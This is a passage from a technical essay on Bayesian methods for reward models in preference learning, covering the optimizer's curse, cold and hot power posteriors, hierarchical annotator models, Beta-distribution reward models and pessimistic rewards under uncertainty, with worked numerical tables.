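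Smith and Winkler's solution is to rank the alternatives by posterior mean. Let mᵢ be the posterior mean of alternative i's true value μᵢ given all the data D, and let i* be the chosen alternative. Since the choice depends only on the data,

E[μ_{i*} | D] = m_{i*}

On average, the true reward of the chosen alternative equals its posterior mean, no matter how many alternatives there are or how hard the optimizer searches.

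The protection depends on the prior and the likelihood. Suppose the true values and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct posterior mean is then half the estimate. A user who believes that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 would take four fifths of the estimate instead:

| Number of alternatives | Highest estimate | Its true value (correct posterior mean) | What the mistaken user expects |
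|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.67 |

The mistaken user still makes the best choice here, because all the estimates shrink by the same factor, but is disappointed by 0.65 with ten alternatives and 1.38 with a thousand. When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice can also be wrong. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins, nine of which hold 45 coins each but have very unreliable labels, the highest being 60. The tenth has a reliable label of 50. Anyone who ignores the difference in reliability picks the box labeled 60, which holds fewer coins than the tenth.

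Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully solves this problem, even in the simple case where the measure is the true value plus noise. The *AISC team report* gives two practical reasons to agree. First, the correct posterior may be too hard to compute, which better sampling would address. Second, priors are hard to specify, and the best-looking actions usually lie far from the data, where the prior matters most. Sampling can't help with this second problem, which arises once a reward model has been optimized against for long enough. The model's posterior means may be excellent for familiar responses, while the highest-scoring response gets its score from weights that no comparison has tested.

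### Sharpening or flattening the posterior

One response to a misspecified model is to predict from a cold or hot posterior, which raises the likelihood to a fixed power β other than 1. Statisticians call this a power posterior. Researchers have argued for values of β both above and below 1.

The argument for sharpening is mostly empirical. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that neural networks sampled from a sharpened posterior often predict better than networks sampled from the true one, which they called the cold posterior effect. They suspected the Gaussian prior on the weights, because a network drawn from it assigns most inputs to the same class. Others blamed data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, making it unclear how many observations the likelihood should count. The effect largely disappeared without augmentation in the long HMC runs reported in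 *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*

Aitchison (2021) offered an explanation that also applies to preference data. Dataset builders often keep only examples on which several people agree, so each kept label represents several votes. Suppose three annotators judge every pair, each chooses the better answer with probability 0.7, and the developer discards pairs on which they disagree. The three votes behind each remaining label are a reason to raise its likelihood to the power 3. But the better answer wins 93 percent of the remaining pairs, so the fitted margin is 2.54 instead of 0.85. Sharpening the posterior concentrates it around the fitted margin but hardly changes the margin itself. To correct the margin, the developer would have to include the discarded pairs in the likelihood.

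Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) argue for flattening the posterior. When a model is wrong, a mixture of several poor parameter settings can predict better than the best single setting, and the posterior may then spread over the poor settings instead of concentrating on the best one. Lowering β, which they call the learning rate, can prevent this. For each candidate β, their SafeBayes method goes through the data in order and computes the average loss of the individual settings on each observation, weighted by the posterior from the earlier observations. It picks the β with the lowest total loss. When the settings' predictions differ, their average loss is higher than the loss of their averaged prediction, so the method penalizes a posterior that predicts well only by mixing them.

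Methods for choosing β from data can give very different values. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, tested five methods on a linear regression that omitted a relevant variable. As n grew from 100 to 5,000, SafeBayes approached a constant β, while Bayesian cross-validation, which picks the β that best predicts each observation from the others, drove β towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/n. This is probably because the regression assumed a noise variance of 1, while the missing variable raised the real variance to 2. Shrinking β keeps the coefficients uncertain as n grows, which gives the predictions about the right spread. But noise in the data then appears as uncertainty about the coefficients, however much data there is.

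Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior still approaches a narrowing Gaussian if β shrinks more slowly than 1/n, and that it generally does not when β shrinks as 1/n. Millard and colleagues' image classifiers were exactly at that limit, with β set to one over the number of training images.

### Why predictions can't choose the temperature

Once a posterior has concentrated, its temperature hardly affects its predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for every β in a fixed positive range, the posterior predictive distribution approaches the one given by the best-fitting parameters as the posterior concentrates. In the paper's simulations with a normal mean, values of β from 0.01 to 100 gave practically the same accuracy even at moderate sample sizes. Choosing β by cross-validation was unstable, and with little data it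 mostly picked zero or infinity.

In the example with 10,000 people who split 60 to 40, the results are:

| β | Predicted share for the thorough answer | Standard deviation of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 60.0% | 0.0020 |

The predictions agree to within half a percentage point, but the caution discount, which depends on the variance, is almost 10,000 times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. A developer therefore can't use held-out comparisons to decide which error bar to use.

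Changing β can correct an error bar if the developer knows what is wrong with it. When 100 annotators made 100 comparisons each, β = 0.01 gives the correct standard deviation of 0.20, because it makes the 10,000 labels count as 100. But one β applies to the whole dataset, so if thousands of people had judged thoroughness and only a few had judged length, no single value would suit both weights. Flattening the posterior also can't fix a wrong centre. For the three ranked answers, β would have to fall to about 0.002 before a 95 percent interval for B's lead over A included the true majority, at which point 10,000 comparisons would count as about 24.

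McLatchie and colleagues draw the same conclusion about calibration in general. If the best-fitting setting is miscalibrated, every power posterior that concentrates around it is miscalibrated too. They mention Wu and Martin's proposal to flatten the likelihood in the prediction step as well. For a choice between two answers, this amounts to multiplying every margin by β, which reduces overconfidence but does not change the ranking.

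Their theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose weights never concentrate as it requires, or directions that the data don't constrain. It also doesn't cover small datasets, and they found that β can matter even with 100 observations. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, sharpening the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with other corruptions such as changes of brightness, and made little difference on average.

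### Modelling the annotators

The usual Bayesian reply to misspecification is to improve the model. For disagreement, this means a hierarchical model, in which each annotator j has their own weights:

w_j = w + e_j

Here w is the population average and e_j is the annotator's deviation from it. The model estimates the spread of the e_j along with the other parameters. It accounts for the number of annotators as well as the number of labels, so 100 labels from one person no longer count as the opinions of 100 people. If the population contains distinct groups, a mixture model would fit better than a single normal distribution.

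No such model can detect disagreement that the data don't record. If each person labels a single pair once, a population in which 60 percent always choose the thorough answer and 40 percent never do produces the same distribution of labels as one in which everyone chooses it with probability 0.6. Even 10,000 such labels can't distinguish the two populations. Asking each person the same question twice can, because people with firm preferences always repeat their choice, while people who choose at random repeat it only 52 percent of the time. If ten annotators all repeat their choices, the likelihood ratio is about 700 to 1 in favour of firm preferences, provided the annotators aren't simply remembering their earlier answers.

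Another approach is to infer the hidden context from examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* gives the reward model up to 16 sample comparisons that reflect one person's or group's taste, and the model returns a Beta distribution over the preference probability for a new pair. Accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent with more examples. This could give each camp its own prediction, but the width of the distribution isn't a reliable measure of ignorance. The paper proves that for a single labelled pair, the optimal confidence under the training objective is 2 + N/c, where N is the number of examples and c is a penalty weight that the developer picks. With 16 examples, the optimal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.053 at c = 1 and 0.006 at c = 0.1, whether or not the pair resembles anything in the training data. A network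 that shares its weights between pairs won't match this optimum exactly, but training still moves it in that direction.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, make the width depend on the number of comparisons. They give each sequence of actions a Beta distribution whose two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. With a uniform starting distribution, 6 wins in 10 comparisons give a standard deviation of 0.14, and 600 wins in 1,000 give 0.015. They train a policy to do well in its worst outcomes, and this policy outperformed other methods in mazes and robot control, especially in the worst cases. However, they learn the Beta distribution from the preference data, use it as a prior, and multiply it by the likelihood of the same data. This counts the comparisons twice, so the resulting posterior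 would be too narrow.

### Acting on the uncertainty

Under a correct model, the posterior mean already corrects for selection, so a developer who cares only about average reward has no reason to subtract anything more. Pessimism about uncertain rewards is a precaution against bad outcomes or a wrong model. Hahami and colleagues show that Bayesian reasoning alone can even point the other way. If the trained language model weights each response by the average of exp(r/λ) over the posterior, uncertainty raises the effective reward, and for a Gaussian the bonus is s²/(2λ). The discount appears when an adversary may replace the posterior with a worse distribution, at a price of λ times the KL divergence between them. The adversary's best choice gives the reward

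−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

which equals μ − s²/(2λ) for a Gaussian. In the introductory example, where the discount cut the rare third answer's score from 0.64 to 0.48, the bonus would instead raise it to 0.80.

For other distributions, the Gaussian formula can be far too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten equally weighted samples give a response a reward of 1 and the other two give it 0:

| λ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian formula |
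|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

In the bottom row, the Gaussian formula gives a reward lower than any of the samples. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the exact formula is biased upwards with few samples and sensitive to a single low score. A large set of AIS samples could make the exact formula usable, with a weighted average replacing the plain one. But missing a mode causes a larger error with that formula. If 99 percent of the posterior gives a response a reward of 1 and the remaining 1 percent gives it 0, the pessimistic reward at λ = 0.1 is 0.46, but a sampler that misses the small mode returns 1.

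Pessimism doesn't help when a wrong model has a narrow posterior. In the example with three ranked answers, B's lead over A is 0.31, and the discount on that lead at λ = 0.1 is less than 0.002. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead penalize disagreement in the preference data. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and they trained it on a mixture of comparisons, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Responses to jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, tended to have widely spread scores because the two aims conflict. Penalizing the spread greatly reduced how often the model preferred the harmful response. Unlike a posterior's width, this spread doesn't vanish with more data.

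The same caution would affect harmless differences in taste. Suppose 60 percent of people value the thorough answer at 1.5 and the terse one at −1.5, the other 40 percent value them the opposite way, and everyone values a bland third answer at 0. The thorough answer's average value is 0.3. With λ = 1, the pessimistic formula gives it −0.66 and the terse answer −1.02, so the bland answer wins. Whether that is the right result depends on how a developer wants to treat people who disagree, which cannot be determined from a posterior over rewards.
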